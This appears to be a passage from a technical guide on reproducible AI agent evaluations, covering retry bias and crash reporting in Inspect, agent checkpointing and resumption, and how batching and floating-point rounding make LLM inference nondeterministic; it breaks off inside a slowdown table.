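UK AISI warns that retries can shift the distribution of results. For example, if only certain inputs trigger a bug in the agent, the harness repeats those attempts more often, which may give them a higher chance of success. UK AISI recommends checking afterwards that the results of retried attempts don't differ significantly from the others.

This check can find the bias in UK AISI's example, but it misses the bias in the 56% example. There, 50 of the 90 attempts that finished the first time succeeded, or 56%. The retried attempts are subject to the same crashes, so their final success rate is also 56%, and comparing the two groups doesn't reveal that both rates are wrong.

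The check can also raise a false alarm. When attempts at hard tasks crash at random, the retried attempts succeed 20% of the time and the others 57.5%, yet retrying gives the correct score. Comparing attempts at the same task would avoid the false alarm but still miss the first bias. To find that bias, the evaluator has to work out from the crashed attempts what stopped them and whether they were on course to succeed.

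### What remains of a failed attempt

How much evidence survives depends on which part of Inspect did the retrying:

| What Inspect repeats | Default | What remains in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| A model request | Unlimited retries | Request identifiers and status codes, for some providers |
| A crashed attempt, with `retry_on_error` | Off | The error and the events from the last model call onward |
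| The unfinished part of a benchmark, in an eval set | Up to 10 retries | The finished attempts; Inspect deletes the failed logs |
| The unfinished part of a run, with `eval-retry` | Only on command | The old log and the new one |

Eval sets remove the evidence that an evaluator needs to check for bias. Once a benchmark has finished successfully, Inspect deletes the logs from its failed runs. Since early October 2026, it has also deleted older logs from processes that stopped abruptly, along with the database of their unsaved attempts. The final log may show 500 finished attempts and no errors, even if 50 earlier attempts crashed.

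Evaluators can keep the failed logs by adding `--no-retry-cleanup` to the command. The extra files take up space, and anyone who analyses the directory has to avoid counting reused attempts twice, but these are minor drawbacks for a published result.

Keeping failed logs also protects against faults in the retry code. According to the UK AISI changelog, until mid-September 2026, if a retry failed, the next one could repeat attempts that had already finished. With the clean-up on, those attempts could be lost. Repeating an attempt adds to the cost and can change the score, because the new attempt may get a different verdict.

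### Runs of mixed versions

When an evaluator continues a run after a week, the code, the model or the scorer may have changed. The new log then combines attempts made under different conditions. Its header records only one commit and one set of software versions, so it can't describe both sets of attempts. The old log would show the difference, but an eval set may have deleted it.

If only the scorer has changed, the evaluator can re-score all the attempts with one version. Inspect's scorers changed several times in 2026. In August, `exact()` began to require the right word order, so "world hello" no longer matches "hello world". In September, panels of judging models began to leave an attempt unscored if no grade had a majority, instead of using the most common grade. An evaluator who upgraded Inspect in the middle of a run would have scores from both the old and new rules, because reused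 attempts keep their existing scores.

Re-scoring can't fix a change that affected the agent. UK AISI marks such changes in Inspect Evals, its collection of more than 200 benchmarks. Its *Task Versioning* document defines versions such as 3-A, where the number goes up when results may no longer be comparable and the letter advances when the way to call the benchmark changes. MLE-Bench went from 3-A to 4-B in February 2026, when the time-out for each attempt became six minutes and the processor and memory limits became adjustable. If a run was split between the two versions, its agents may have worked under different limits.

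The simplest solution is to finish the run with the old code. UK AISI's *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* shows how to find the commit that introduced 4-B in the project's history and use the one before it. This restores the benchmark's code, but the evaluator also needs the old version of Inspect and the old container images. The evaluator may be unable to restore a hosted model, in which case only a new run gives a score for a single version.

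Comparing results from before and after the interruption doesn't show whether a change mattered, because the tasks that finished before it are often the quick ones. A better test is to rerun a random sample of those tasks with the new version. But with 50 tasks and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 10 percentage points, so the test will reveal only large effects.

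A retry can also use unintended settings even when nothing has been upgraded. Until mid-September 2026, `eval-retry` didn't always reuse the model roles in the original log, such as the choice of grading model, so two different models could have graded one run. Until late October, an eval set could keep using the old log's sandbox setting after the evaluator had changed it.

### What to report

Readers need to know how many attempts crashed, why, and what the evaluator did about each kind of crash. They also need to know how many attempts were reused, when those attempts originally ran, and which versions of the code, model and scorer each launch used. Start times help identify reused attempts, since an attempt that started before its log was created must come from an earlier launch.

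A short statement is enough. For example:

> We planned 1,500 attempts. On the first try, 1,380 finished, and 690 of those succeeded. Provider errors stopped 70, which we retried once; 35 then succeeded and 35 failed. Another 50 ran out of memory, and we counted them as failures. We ran 600 of the attempts on 3 September and the rest on 9 September, with the same code, model and scorer versions.

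The score is 725 out of 1,500, or 48.3%. The same figures give 46% if all 120 crashes count as failures and 54% if they all count as successes. If another team reports 52% for a rival agent without mentioning crashes, the treatment of crashes alone might explain the difference.

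## Resuming an attempt from the middle

A harness that reuses finished attempts still has to repeat the unfinished ones. This costs little when attempts last minutes, but some now last a day. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents do machine-learning research for 12 to 24 hours, with interruptions from rate limits, network failures, machine crashes and exhausted budgets. If failures strike at random, once every ten hours on average, an attempt of *L* hours finishes without one with probability

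e^(−*L*/10)

If failures occur at random, once every ten hours on average, an eight-hour attempt has a 45% chance of finishing without one, and a 24-hour attempt has a 9% chance. A harness that restarts from the beginning after every failure would need about 100 hours of running time, on average, to complete the 24-hour attempt.

The alternative is to save a *checkpoint*, a state from which the unfinished attempt can continue. This is harder than saving a document because the state is in several places: the conversation is in the harness, the agent's files are in the sandbox, and running programs are in the sandbox's memory.

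### How Inspect saves a checkpoint

UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes Inspect's method, which evaluators turn on with `--checkpoint`. Inspect saves the agent's own state (such as its message history), chosen directories in the sandbox, and the attempt's list of events. It does this in four steps:

1. **Signal.** At each turn boundary, the scaffold calls a function named `tick()`. Inspect then decides whether a checkpoint is due.
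2. **Capture.** If so, Inspect writes the agent's state and the events to disk and copies the chosen directories out of the sandbox.
3. **Record.** Inspect writes a small numbered file, such as `ckpt-00007.json`. The checkpoint is valid only once this file exists.
4. **Log.** Inspect adds an event to the transcript with the checkpoint's turn, duration and size.

The record file guards against a crash during the second step. If the machine fails partway through copying, there is no record file, so Inspect discards the partial copy and uses the previous checkpoint.

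Restoring a mixture of old and new state can be worse than restoring an old checkpoint. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds "b" to a file containing "a". If the files are restored from after this command but the agent's memory is restored from before it, the agent adds the letter again and the file contains "abb". *Belayer* (2026), which describes a recovery system for training agents, therefore requires the files, the running programs and the conversation to come from the same point.

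Inspect's built-in agents, such as `react()`, support checkpoints. Anyone who writes a different scaffold has to add the signal and register each variable that Inspect should save. An unregistered variable returns to its initial value after a crash. For example, if a scaffold allows three submissions but doesn't register the count, an agent that used two before the crash gets three more.

### When to save

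| Trigger | Example | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Every 3 turns | The evaluator wants checkpoints at predictable steps |
| Time | Every 15 minutes | The evaluator wants to limit the hours of lost work |
| Tokens | Every 500,000 tokens (the default) | The evaluator wants to limit the cost of lost work |
| Manual | When the scaffold asks | The scaffold's author knows which moments matter |

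Inspect never interrupts a turn, so a checkpoint that comes due mid-turn is saved at the next turn boundary. If the agent starts a two-hour training job and waits for it, Inspect saves no checkpoint for those two hours, whatever the setting. The default can also be too sparse for shorter attempts. The average SWE-bench attempt in Bjarnason and colleagues' study used 426,000 tokens and would end before its first checkpoint.

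Frequent checkpoints waste time on saving, while rare ones waste more work at each crash. Let *C* be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, *T* the interval between checkpoints and μ the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the running time. A crash comes on average halfway through an interval, so crashes destroy a share *T*/(2μ). The total waste,

*C*/*T* + *T*/(2μ)

is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

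*T* ≈ √(2μ*C*)

*Impact of fault prediction on checkpointing strategies* (2012) calls this Young's formula, and *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains it by the same balance. If saving takes 30 seconds and failures come every 10 hours, the best interval is √(2 × 36,000 × 30) ≈ 1,470 seconds, or about 25 minutes. The waste is then about 4.1%, compared with 5.8% for an interval of either 10 minutes or an hour, so a rough estimate of the best interval is good enough.

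*A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) warns that the formula holds only if the time between failures is long compared with the time it takes to save. The formula also assumes that both times stay constant, but an agent's directories often grow during an attempt. Inspect logs the duration of each checkpoint, so evaluators can measure *C* in a short trial, but they may have to guess μ.

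### Two ways to copy the files

By default, Inspect copies the sandbox's files with restic, a backup program that stores only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. The other method writes a complete compressed archive at each checkpoint.

Restic is better than an archive when most files stay the same. If an agent has a 3 GB dataset in its home directory and changes 10 MB of code between checkpoints, restic copies about 3.2 GB over 20 checkpoints. Twenty archives would hold 60 GB before compression. But if the agent trains a model and rewrites a 3 GB file each time, restic also has to copy most of the data again. An archive is simpler in that case because Inspect can restore it from a single file.

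Inspect has to install restic in the sandbox, whereas the archive method uses tools that nearly every image already has. But restic encrypts its copies, while the archive method stores any passwords in the agent's files as plain text in the checkpoint storage. With either method, a checkpoint fails if it has to move more than 4 GiB out of one sandbox, unless the evaluator raises the limit. The attempt normally continues after a failed checkpoint, with only a warning in the log. Evaluators can instead set how many consecutive failures they will accept before the attempt stops.

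### What comes back and what doesn't

When the evaluator retries the run, Inspect starts a fresh sandbox, runs the task's setup script and copies the saved directories into place. It also restores the agent's state and the earlier events, which appear in the new log under the heading `prior_run`. The agent then continues from the checkpoint. If there is no checkpoint, the attempt starts from the beginning.

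Anything else in the old sandbox is gone:

| What Inspect doesn't restore | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Running programs and their memory | A web server or a half-finished training job has stopped |
| Shell sessions | The agent is in a different directory, without the variables it had set |
| Open connections | The agent has to log in to a database again |
| Files outside the chosen directories | System packages that the agent installed are missing |
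| Directories named `.cache` | The agent has to download a model's weights again |
| The state of outside services | An order placed after the checkpoint still exists, and the agent may place it again |

By default, Inspect saves only the home directory of the sandbox's user. If the Django project is outside it, in a directory such as `/testbed`, the resumed agent would lose its edits, as it does when Harbor loads an old conversation into a new sandbox. An evaluator who adds `/testbed` also has to list the home directory to keep saving it, because an explicit list replaces the default. Inspect leaves out `.cache` directories even when the evaluator lists them.

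Some files prevent an attempt from resuming. Restoration runs with full administrator rights, so Inspect first checks the saved files for anything that could be misused. For example, it rejects programs with the setuid bit, which lets a program run with its owner's rights. Creating such a program may be part of a correct solution to a computer-security task, so an agent that has made this progress could be unable to resume after a crash, while a less successful one can.

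Outside services need a different approach, since the harness can't restore a server it doesn't control. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) mentions ACRFence, a system that records irreversible tool effects and uses the record when it restores an agent. *Planarian* (2026) describes checkpoints that also cover the affected state of remote services, even those with no checkpoint function. For most evaluations it is simpler to put a copy of the service inside the sandbox, where the agent can't affect anything real.

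### A server that disappears

Suppose an agent has to repair a booking website. At turn 30 it starts the web server in the background, and the server's reply goes into the conversation. At turn 40, Inspect saves a checkpoint. At turn 44, the machine runs out of memory.

After the restart, the conversation ends at turn 40 and the agent's edits are back on disk, but no server is running. The agent sends a test booking, as it might have done anyway, and gets "connection refused". In the uninterrupted attempt, the server would have answered. What happens next depends on how the agent interprets the error:

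- It sees that the server has stopped, starts it again and continues, at the cost of a few turns.
- It assumes that its last edit broke the server and undoes a correct repair.
- It restarts the server, which now loads the edited settings for the first time. This reveals a mistake that the old server, still running with the old settings, would have hidden until the end.

The crash makes the second outcome worse than the uninterrupted attempt and may make the third one better. In a fourth possible outcome, the agent treats its work as finished and never contacts the server again. If the scorer sends requests to the server, the attempt fails even though the repair is correct.

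A message such as "the sandbox has restarted and background programs have stopped" would make the second outcome less likely. But it would also prompt the agent to check its work, which it might not have done otherwise. UK AISI leaves the agent to handle the loss of running programs.

Restarting can also remove a problem. If a program had slowly been using up the sandbox's memory, the fresh sandbox starts with that memory free. But if large files had filled the disk and they are in a saved directory, Inspect restores them, and the attempt may soon crash again.

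### Time and token limits

With each checkpoint, Inspect saves the tokens, money, turns and time the attempt has used, and it continues counting from those totals after a restart. Suppose an attempt with a limit of 10 million tokens saves a checkpoint at 6 million and crashes at 6.4 million. The resumed agent has 4 million tokens left. If it uses them all, the evaluator pays for 10.4 million, so a cost report should include the 0.4 million used between the checkpoint and the crash.

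The time limit likewise excludes both the time spent on lost work and the wait before the restart. An agent that reads the sandbox's clock will still detect the gap, and may underestimate its remaining time and hurry.

*ResearchGym* has a stricter rule for money. Its harness adds the estimated cost of a crashed session to the attempt's spending, so that the lost work can't push the total over budget. The same rule applied to tokens would leave the agent in the example with 3.6 million. The drawback is that the agent has less to work with because of a crash it may not have caused.

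Inspect restores the usage counted against limits on the whole attempt, but not against limits on parts of it. A helper agent that had used 400,000 of its 500,000 tokens could get another 500,000. Checkpoints from older versions of Inspect don't restore usage at all, so the agent in the example would get another 10 million tokens after the crash, 16 million in total. If only the scoring remains, Inspect doesn't enforce the time limits again, so an attempt that used all its time can still get a score.

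### Hawk

METR runs Inspect evaluations on Hawk, its own platform, which keeps checkpoints in Amazon's cloud storage. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* explains that checkpoints are off by default. When an evaluator turns them on, Hawk saves one every 10 minutes if the agent's scaffold supports them. METR notes that most current agents don't. A run with an unsupported agent looks normal but produces no checkpoints, and the evaluator may not find out until the run crashes. METR therefore recommends a short trial run to confirm that checkpoint events appear in the transcript.

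Missing files are another risk. Inspect saves the home directory by default, but Hawk saves no sandbox files unless the task or the evaluator names some directories. An evaluator could therefore see checkpoint events throughout the trial run and still lose all the agent's files in a crash. The agent would resume with its full conversation in a sandbox that contains only the original task. If the evaluator sets a list of directories for the whole run, it replaces any list set by the task.

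To continue after a crash, the evaluator runs `hawk eval-set resume`, optionally with a corrected configuration. For example, if an agent works for ten hours and the scorer then crashes on its answer, the evaluator can fix the scorer and resume without repeating the agent's work, because Inspect saves a checkpoint when the agent finishes.

| Safe to change before resuming | Not safe |
|---|---|
| Scorers | The agent or solver |
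| Token, time and cost limits | The number of epochs |
| Number of retries | The saved directories |
| Model and cost configuration | A version of the benchmark that changes the form of its tasks |

Hawk doesn't check whether a new configuration is compatible. If it isn't, the run fails later, inside Inspect, without a clear explanation.

"Safe" here means only that the checkpoint will load; the score may not be comparable. If the evaluator raises the token limit from 10 million to 15 million before resuming, only the unfinished attempts get the extra 5 million. Changing the model or scorer causes the same problems as in any run that mixes versions.

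### Saving running programs too

Some systems avoid the missing-server problem by using CRIU, a Linux tool that saves a running program's memory to disk and can later continue the program from that point. The main problem is that saving is slow. In tests by Wu and colleagues, saving 64 sandboxes at once, each with 1 GB of memory, took 47 seconds.

The Crab system checkpoints memory only when necessary. A monitor in the operating system's kernel checks after each turn whether any files or long-running programs have changed. In its developers' tests, 70% to 87% of turns changed neither, so Crab skipped the checkpoint. When a checkpoint is needed, Crab saves it while the agent waits for the model's next response. If the response arrives first, Crab holds it back until the checkpoint is complete.

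Wu and colleagues tested Crab on 100 tasks for each of three agents, two on Terminal-Bench and one on SWE-bench. They recorded a successful attempt at each task, replayed its model responses and caused one crash at a random point. Every attempt recovered with Crab, and the runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs without a crash. Half of all checkpoints took 0.1 seconds or less, and 99% took at most about a second. By contrast, saving everything after every turn made one agent's runs up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a machine.

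DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, has built a similar system, Waypoint. DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026) explains that it was formerly called Checkpoint-lite and combines CRIU with OverlayFS, which stores changes to files in a separate layer. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration*, compared an early version with other tools. The times below are for saving and restoring together, in seconds:

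| Tool | What it saves | Almost no data | 2 GB of memory | 2 GB of files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIU | Memory | 0.06 | 1.4 | – |
| Docker | Files | 0.4 | – | 6.9 |
| Podman | Files | 0.8 | – | 12.9 |
| Podman with CRIU | Both | 1.7 | 18.2 | 26.6 |
| Checkpoint-lite | Both | 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Amazon virtual machine | Whole machine | 353 | Not reported | Not reported |

Checkpoint-lite was much faster than the other container tool that saved both memory and files. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports newer, preliminary results for saving only. Copying the files took 66 milliseconds regardless of their size. Saving 1 GB of memory and files took 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for Podman with CRIU.

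Waypoint also saves the terminal session, including the current directory, the variables the agent has set and its background jobs. DAPLab's *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026), written by Waypoint's developers, reports an experiment in which agents on Terminal-Bench returned to earlier states to try other solutions. Podman with CRIU did worse than Docker, although it saved more. DAPLab attributes this to Podman's slower checkpoints and to the missing terminal state confusing the agent. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

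Saving memory doesn't restore everything either. A restored program can't continue its old connection to an outside server, because the server's record of that connection has changed since the save. The system in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) uses Podman and CRIU to save browser sessions, and closes all such connections during restoration so that programs can open new ones. Crab also needs control of the host machine, which an evaluator who rents ready-made sandboxes may not have. For a short benchmark with few crashes, restarting the affected attempts may take less work than setting up either system.

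### Do resumed attempts get the same scores?

No one appears to have published a comparison of scores from attempts that Inspect resumed with scores from uninterrupted attempts. The closest evidence is another experiment by Wu and colleagues. They chose 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent had solved in a clean run, crashed each attempt once and tried several ways of recovering. They ran the experiment both with recorded model responses and with a live model.

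| What the agent had after the crash | Solved with recorded responses | Solved with a live model |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh start from the beginning | 100% | 100% |
| Its conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Its conversation only | 6% | 28% |

A live model can repair some of the damage. With only its conversation, it solved 28% of the tasks, whereas the recorded responses, which couldn't adapt, solved 6%. But when it also had the files, the live model solved 34%, less than the recording did. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent may notice missing state and take corrective actions that disturb the attempt further. The live model solved only three more tasks with the files than without them, so this experiment can't show how much the files helped it.

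The researchers selected tasks that the agent had already solved, so some drop in the success rate on a second try would be normal even without a crash. This probably explains little of the drop here, since the live agent solved all 50 tasks again when it started from the beginning.

Inspect's checkpoints are most like the middle row, but they may hold fewer files because Inspect saves only chosen directories. Resuming an agent with Hawk's default settings corresponds to the bottom row. The loss also depends on the benchmark. In the larger test with recorded responses, restoring the conversation and files was enough for all 100 SWE-bench tasks but only 28% or 42% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, depending on the agent. SWE-bench scores a set of edits, while many Terminal-Bench tasks depend on programs that keep running. An evaluator can resume a Django attempt with much more confidence than the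 booking website attempt, as long as the checkpoint includes the project's directory.

Scaffolds also resume in different ways, which can distort a comparison between agents. *ResearchGym* restored the full message history of its own agent and removed any tool call that the crash had left without a result. Claude Code's resume function didn't work reliably at the time, so the harness gave a new session the old transcript as text, cut to 140,000 characters (about 35,000 tokens) if necessary. An agent that had worked for a day could therefore lose much of its history. Codex sometimes started an empty conversation after a failure without reporting an error, and the harness had to detect and stop this.

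A direct test would continue each attempt twice from the same checkpoint, once in the original sandbox and once in a restored one. The two copies should succeed equally often, though they needn't take the same steps. If their verdicts differed in 20% of 200 pairs, the standard error of the difference in success rates would be about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a loss as large as the one in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but not one of two or three points.

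Such a test would also have to separate failed restorations from agent failures. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, does this by comparing recorded tool outputs and hashes of the restored state before the model takes its first step. If the model's server rejects the restored conversation, the benchmark counts the attempt as not recovered but reports it separately. These checks can miss differences, for example in a background program that hasn't yet produced any output.

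Leaving resumed attempts out of the score can bias it, just as dropping crashed ones can, because long attempts are the most likely to be interrupted by a failure. It is better to keep them, mark them in the results and rerun a random sample of them from the beginning for comparison.

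## Why the same model gives different answers to the same request

Two copies of an attempt can diverge even if a checkpoint has restored everything, because the model may respond differently to the same request. By design, the server usually picks each token at random, using probabilities that the model supplies. Those probabilities may also vary slightly each time, because rounding errors can depend on what else the server is processing. A temperature of zero removes the random choice, but rounding can still change the answer.

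### Temperature and seed

For every token it might write next, a model calculates a score, or *logit*. The server turns the logits *z* into probabilities with the formula

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with logits of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their chances are 73% and 27%. At 0.5 they are 88% and 12%. At zero the formula no longer works, so the server simply takes the token with the highest logit, a method known as greedy decoding.

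A seed makes the random choices repeatable. It is the starting number from which a computer generates "random" numbers by a fixed rule, so the same seed gives the same numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the usual sampling function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, doesn't give repeatable draws when a server processes several requests together in a batch. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, therefore has its own function. It calculates noise from the request's seed, adds the noise to the logits and picks the token with the highest total, so the same logits and seed always give the same token.

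The temperature and seed control only how the server chooses a token from the logits. If the logits change, the choice can change too, even when both settings stay the same.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, with a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an example with three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but only three digits fit, so the computer stores 1250.

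With three numbers, the result can depend on the order. Take 1230, 4 and 4:

- (1230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding the other 4 gives 1230 again.
- 1230 + (4 + 4): the small numbers make 8, and 1238 rounds to 1240.

The order of addition also affects results in BF16, the 16-bit format in which most models run. BF16 has eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008 in BF16, while adding each to 1 in turn gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, both orders give the same result here, though other sums can still differ.

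### How other requests change the order

A server saves time by processing many requests together in a *batch*. It runs the model as a series of *kernels*, small programs that divide a calculation among the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU). The best way to divide the work depends on how much there is, so the batch size can change the order in which a kernel adds the numbers for any one request. Thinking Machines Lab describes how this happens in three operations.

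**Normalisation** rescales a list of numbers using the sum of their squares. In a large batch, each core can add up one list from start to finish. In a small batch, this would leave cores idle, so the kernel may split each list among several cores and combine their subtotals. This moves the brackets in the sum, as in the example with 1230.

**Matrix multiplication** calculates each output number as a sum of many products. The kernel normally gives each core a rectangular tile of the output. A small batch has too few tiles to occupy every core, so the kernel may split each sum across several cores. It may also switch to a different hardware instruction, which can add the numbers in a different order.

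Attention combines information from all the earlier tokens in a conversation. To keep the cores busy, the kernel often divides the conversation into parts. It may split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 in one batch but use a different number of parts in another, which can change the sum. Prompt caching can also change the sum. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and the server has saved its work on 80 tokens and has to process 48 more. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the saved tokens and two for the new ones. Without the cache, the same 128 tokens would fill four blocks.

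A server is *batch-invariant* if it always divides the work the same way. Most servers are not, so a user's result depends on how many other people are using the server. Processors other than GPUs have the same problem.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of load alone. Qwen3-30B-A3B was given the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K at temperature zero, first 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. The model's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. The changes largely cancelled out, so accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

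An evaluator with a private server has the same problem, because the server batches the evaluation's own attempts together. Changing the number of parallel attempts changes the rounding. Inspect Flow is right to treat two runs that differ only in that number as the same evaluation, but they probably won't produce the same tokens.

### From a rounding error to a different action

Most rounding errors have no visible effect, because the top token's logit is usually far above the second's. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong et al., 2026) measured this gap at 2.6 million positions in the output of three models. At about 1% of positions, the gap was at most 0.1. A gap of 0.1 corresponds to probabilities of about 52.5% and 47.5% if no other token is plausible. Running the same models in BF16 on different types of GPU typically shifted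 the gap by 0.06, enough to change which token ranked first at some of these positions.

If each token has a chance *p* of changing, the chance that a text of *L* tokens changes somewhere is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing between runs, the chance that at least one changes is about 10% for a 1,000-token output and 63% for a 10,000-token output. Long outputs are therefore much harder to reproduce than short ones. After one token changes, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the response can be completely different.

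For an agent, the change may affect which tool it uses. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) gave a model 188 requests that required a function call, and changing the batch shape changed the call in two of them. Two cases give only a rough rate, but at about 1% per call, around a third of attempts with 40 calls would contain at least one changed call. Each changed call can return a different output, as in the two Django attempts.

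### Why thread timing is rarely the cause

People often blame the differing answers on the timing of the GPU's cores, which Thinking Machines Lab calls a common misunderstanding. In this account, the cores add their subtotals to a shared total as they finish, and since they finish in a slightly different order each time, the rounding differs. As an example, Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage in which Yuan and colleagues say that thread scheduling determines the order of addition.

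Some kernels do work this way, using an operation called an atomic add, which guarantees that every subtotal is counted but doesn't fix the order. But the *forward pass*, the calculation that leads from a prompt to the next token's logits, usually contains no atomic adds. Kernel designers have found ways to combine subtotals in a fixed order with little loss of performance. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time.

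A server that received exactly the same set of requests, grouped in the same way, would normally give the same answers. The answers seem random to each user because the other users' requests change. Yuan and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation well, since they deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware.

Qi and colleagues found an exception when they sent one request at a time to Qwen3-8B on an H100 GPU and still got different texts from identical runs. The differences disappeared when they turned off the attention kernel from cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks. In one case, a logit had changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step. This is the smallest change that BF16 can represent at that size, but it reversed the order of the top two tokens. They don't establish what happened inside the kernel. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* points to another exception. vLLM, another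 popular program for serving models, normally uses atomic adds for part of the calculation when a model has a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning.

### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large downloadable model. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

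All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so most of the variation arose later, among the answers that said "Queens".

Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones. For matrix multiplication, these use one configuration for every batch size. For attention, they fix the size of the parts instead of their number, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

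The change made the server slower. In a separate test on one GPU, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with vLLM's normal settings. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with one that had a better attention kernel. Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimise the code.

### Precision, hardware and reasoning models

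Yuan and colleagues studied how repeating an evaluation on a different machine affects its results. A later version of their paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which write out long reasoning before they answer. They ran each model at temperature zero in 12 configurations, covering every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

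The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 easier ones. FP16 is a 16-bit format with 11 binary digits of precision, three more than BF16.

| Model | AIME'24: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
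| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The largest value, 9.15 points, is equivalent to only two or three AIME'24 problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. The individual answers changed far more than the scores did. In BF16, over 90% of this model's MATH500 answers differed at some point in the text from one configuration to another, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On AIME'24, the length of its answers to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

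Reasoning models varied more in BF16 on both benchmarks. They write longer texts, and Yuan and colleagues found that the models' two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. In one example, "know" was more likely than "have" in one run and less likely in another.

The paper also argues that rounding adds variation when the temperature is above zero, but the evidence for this is weaker. Over 16 sampled runs on AIME'24, the averages for different configurations had standard deviations of up to 1.9 points. But ordinary sampling could make averages over 16 runs of 30 problems vary by as much as 2.3 points, and with 64 runs one model varied more in FP32 than in BF16. Rounding may have changed which answers the model gave without making the averages less stable.

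Running everything in FP32 would largely solve the problem, but it takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each set to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Higher precision makes changes rarer but doesn't rule them out. Cooper and colleagues found that answers with LayerCast still differed between types of GPU on up to 0.5% of problems. They wrote new kernels, ReproFuse, which add numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the calculation. ReproFuse also avoids the GPU's specialised matrix hardware, whose arithmetic differs between generations. Its matrix multiplications matched bit for bit on three types of GPU. In tests of three models on four benchmarks, only one problem gave different text,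 because of an attention kernel that ReproFuse doesn't replace. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

By late 2026, evaluators no longer had to write their own kernels. They could set `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` in vLLM or add `--enable-deterministic-inference` in SGLang. LMSYS announced the SGLang option within weeks of the Thinking Machines post.

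vLLM still describes its mode as a beta version. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onward and on some AMD and Intel processors, and a separate vLLM page covers Huawei's Ascend chips. The list of tested models includes DeepSeek-V3 and R1, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and many versions of Qwen and Llama. Qwen3-32B, the model in the Django example, isn't on the list, though vLLM notes that other models may work.

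SGLang's deterministic mode originally supported only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now includes an example with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token. The choice of attention kernel matters for agent evaluations because, with FlashInfer, the deterministic mode can't reuse its work on earlier text and processes the whole conversation again at every turn. The FlashAttention 3 and Triton kernels don't have this limitation.

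Estimates of the slowdown vary widely:

| Test | Deterministic mode | Time compared with normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Modified vLLM | 1.6 times |
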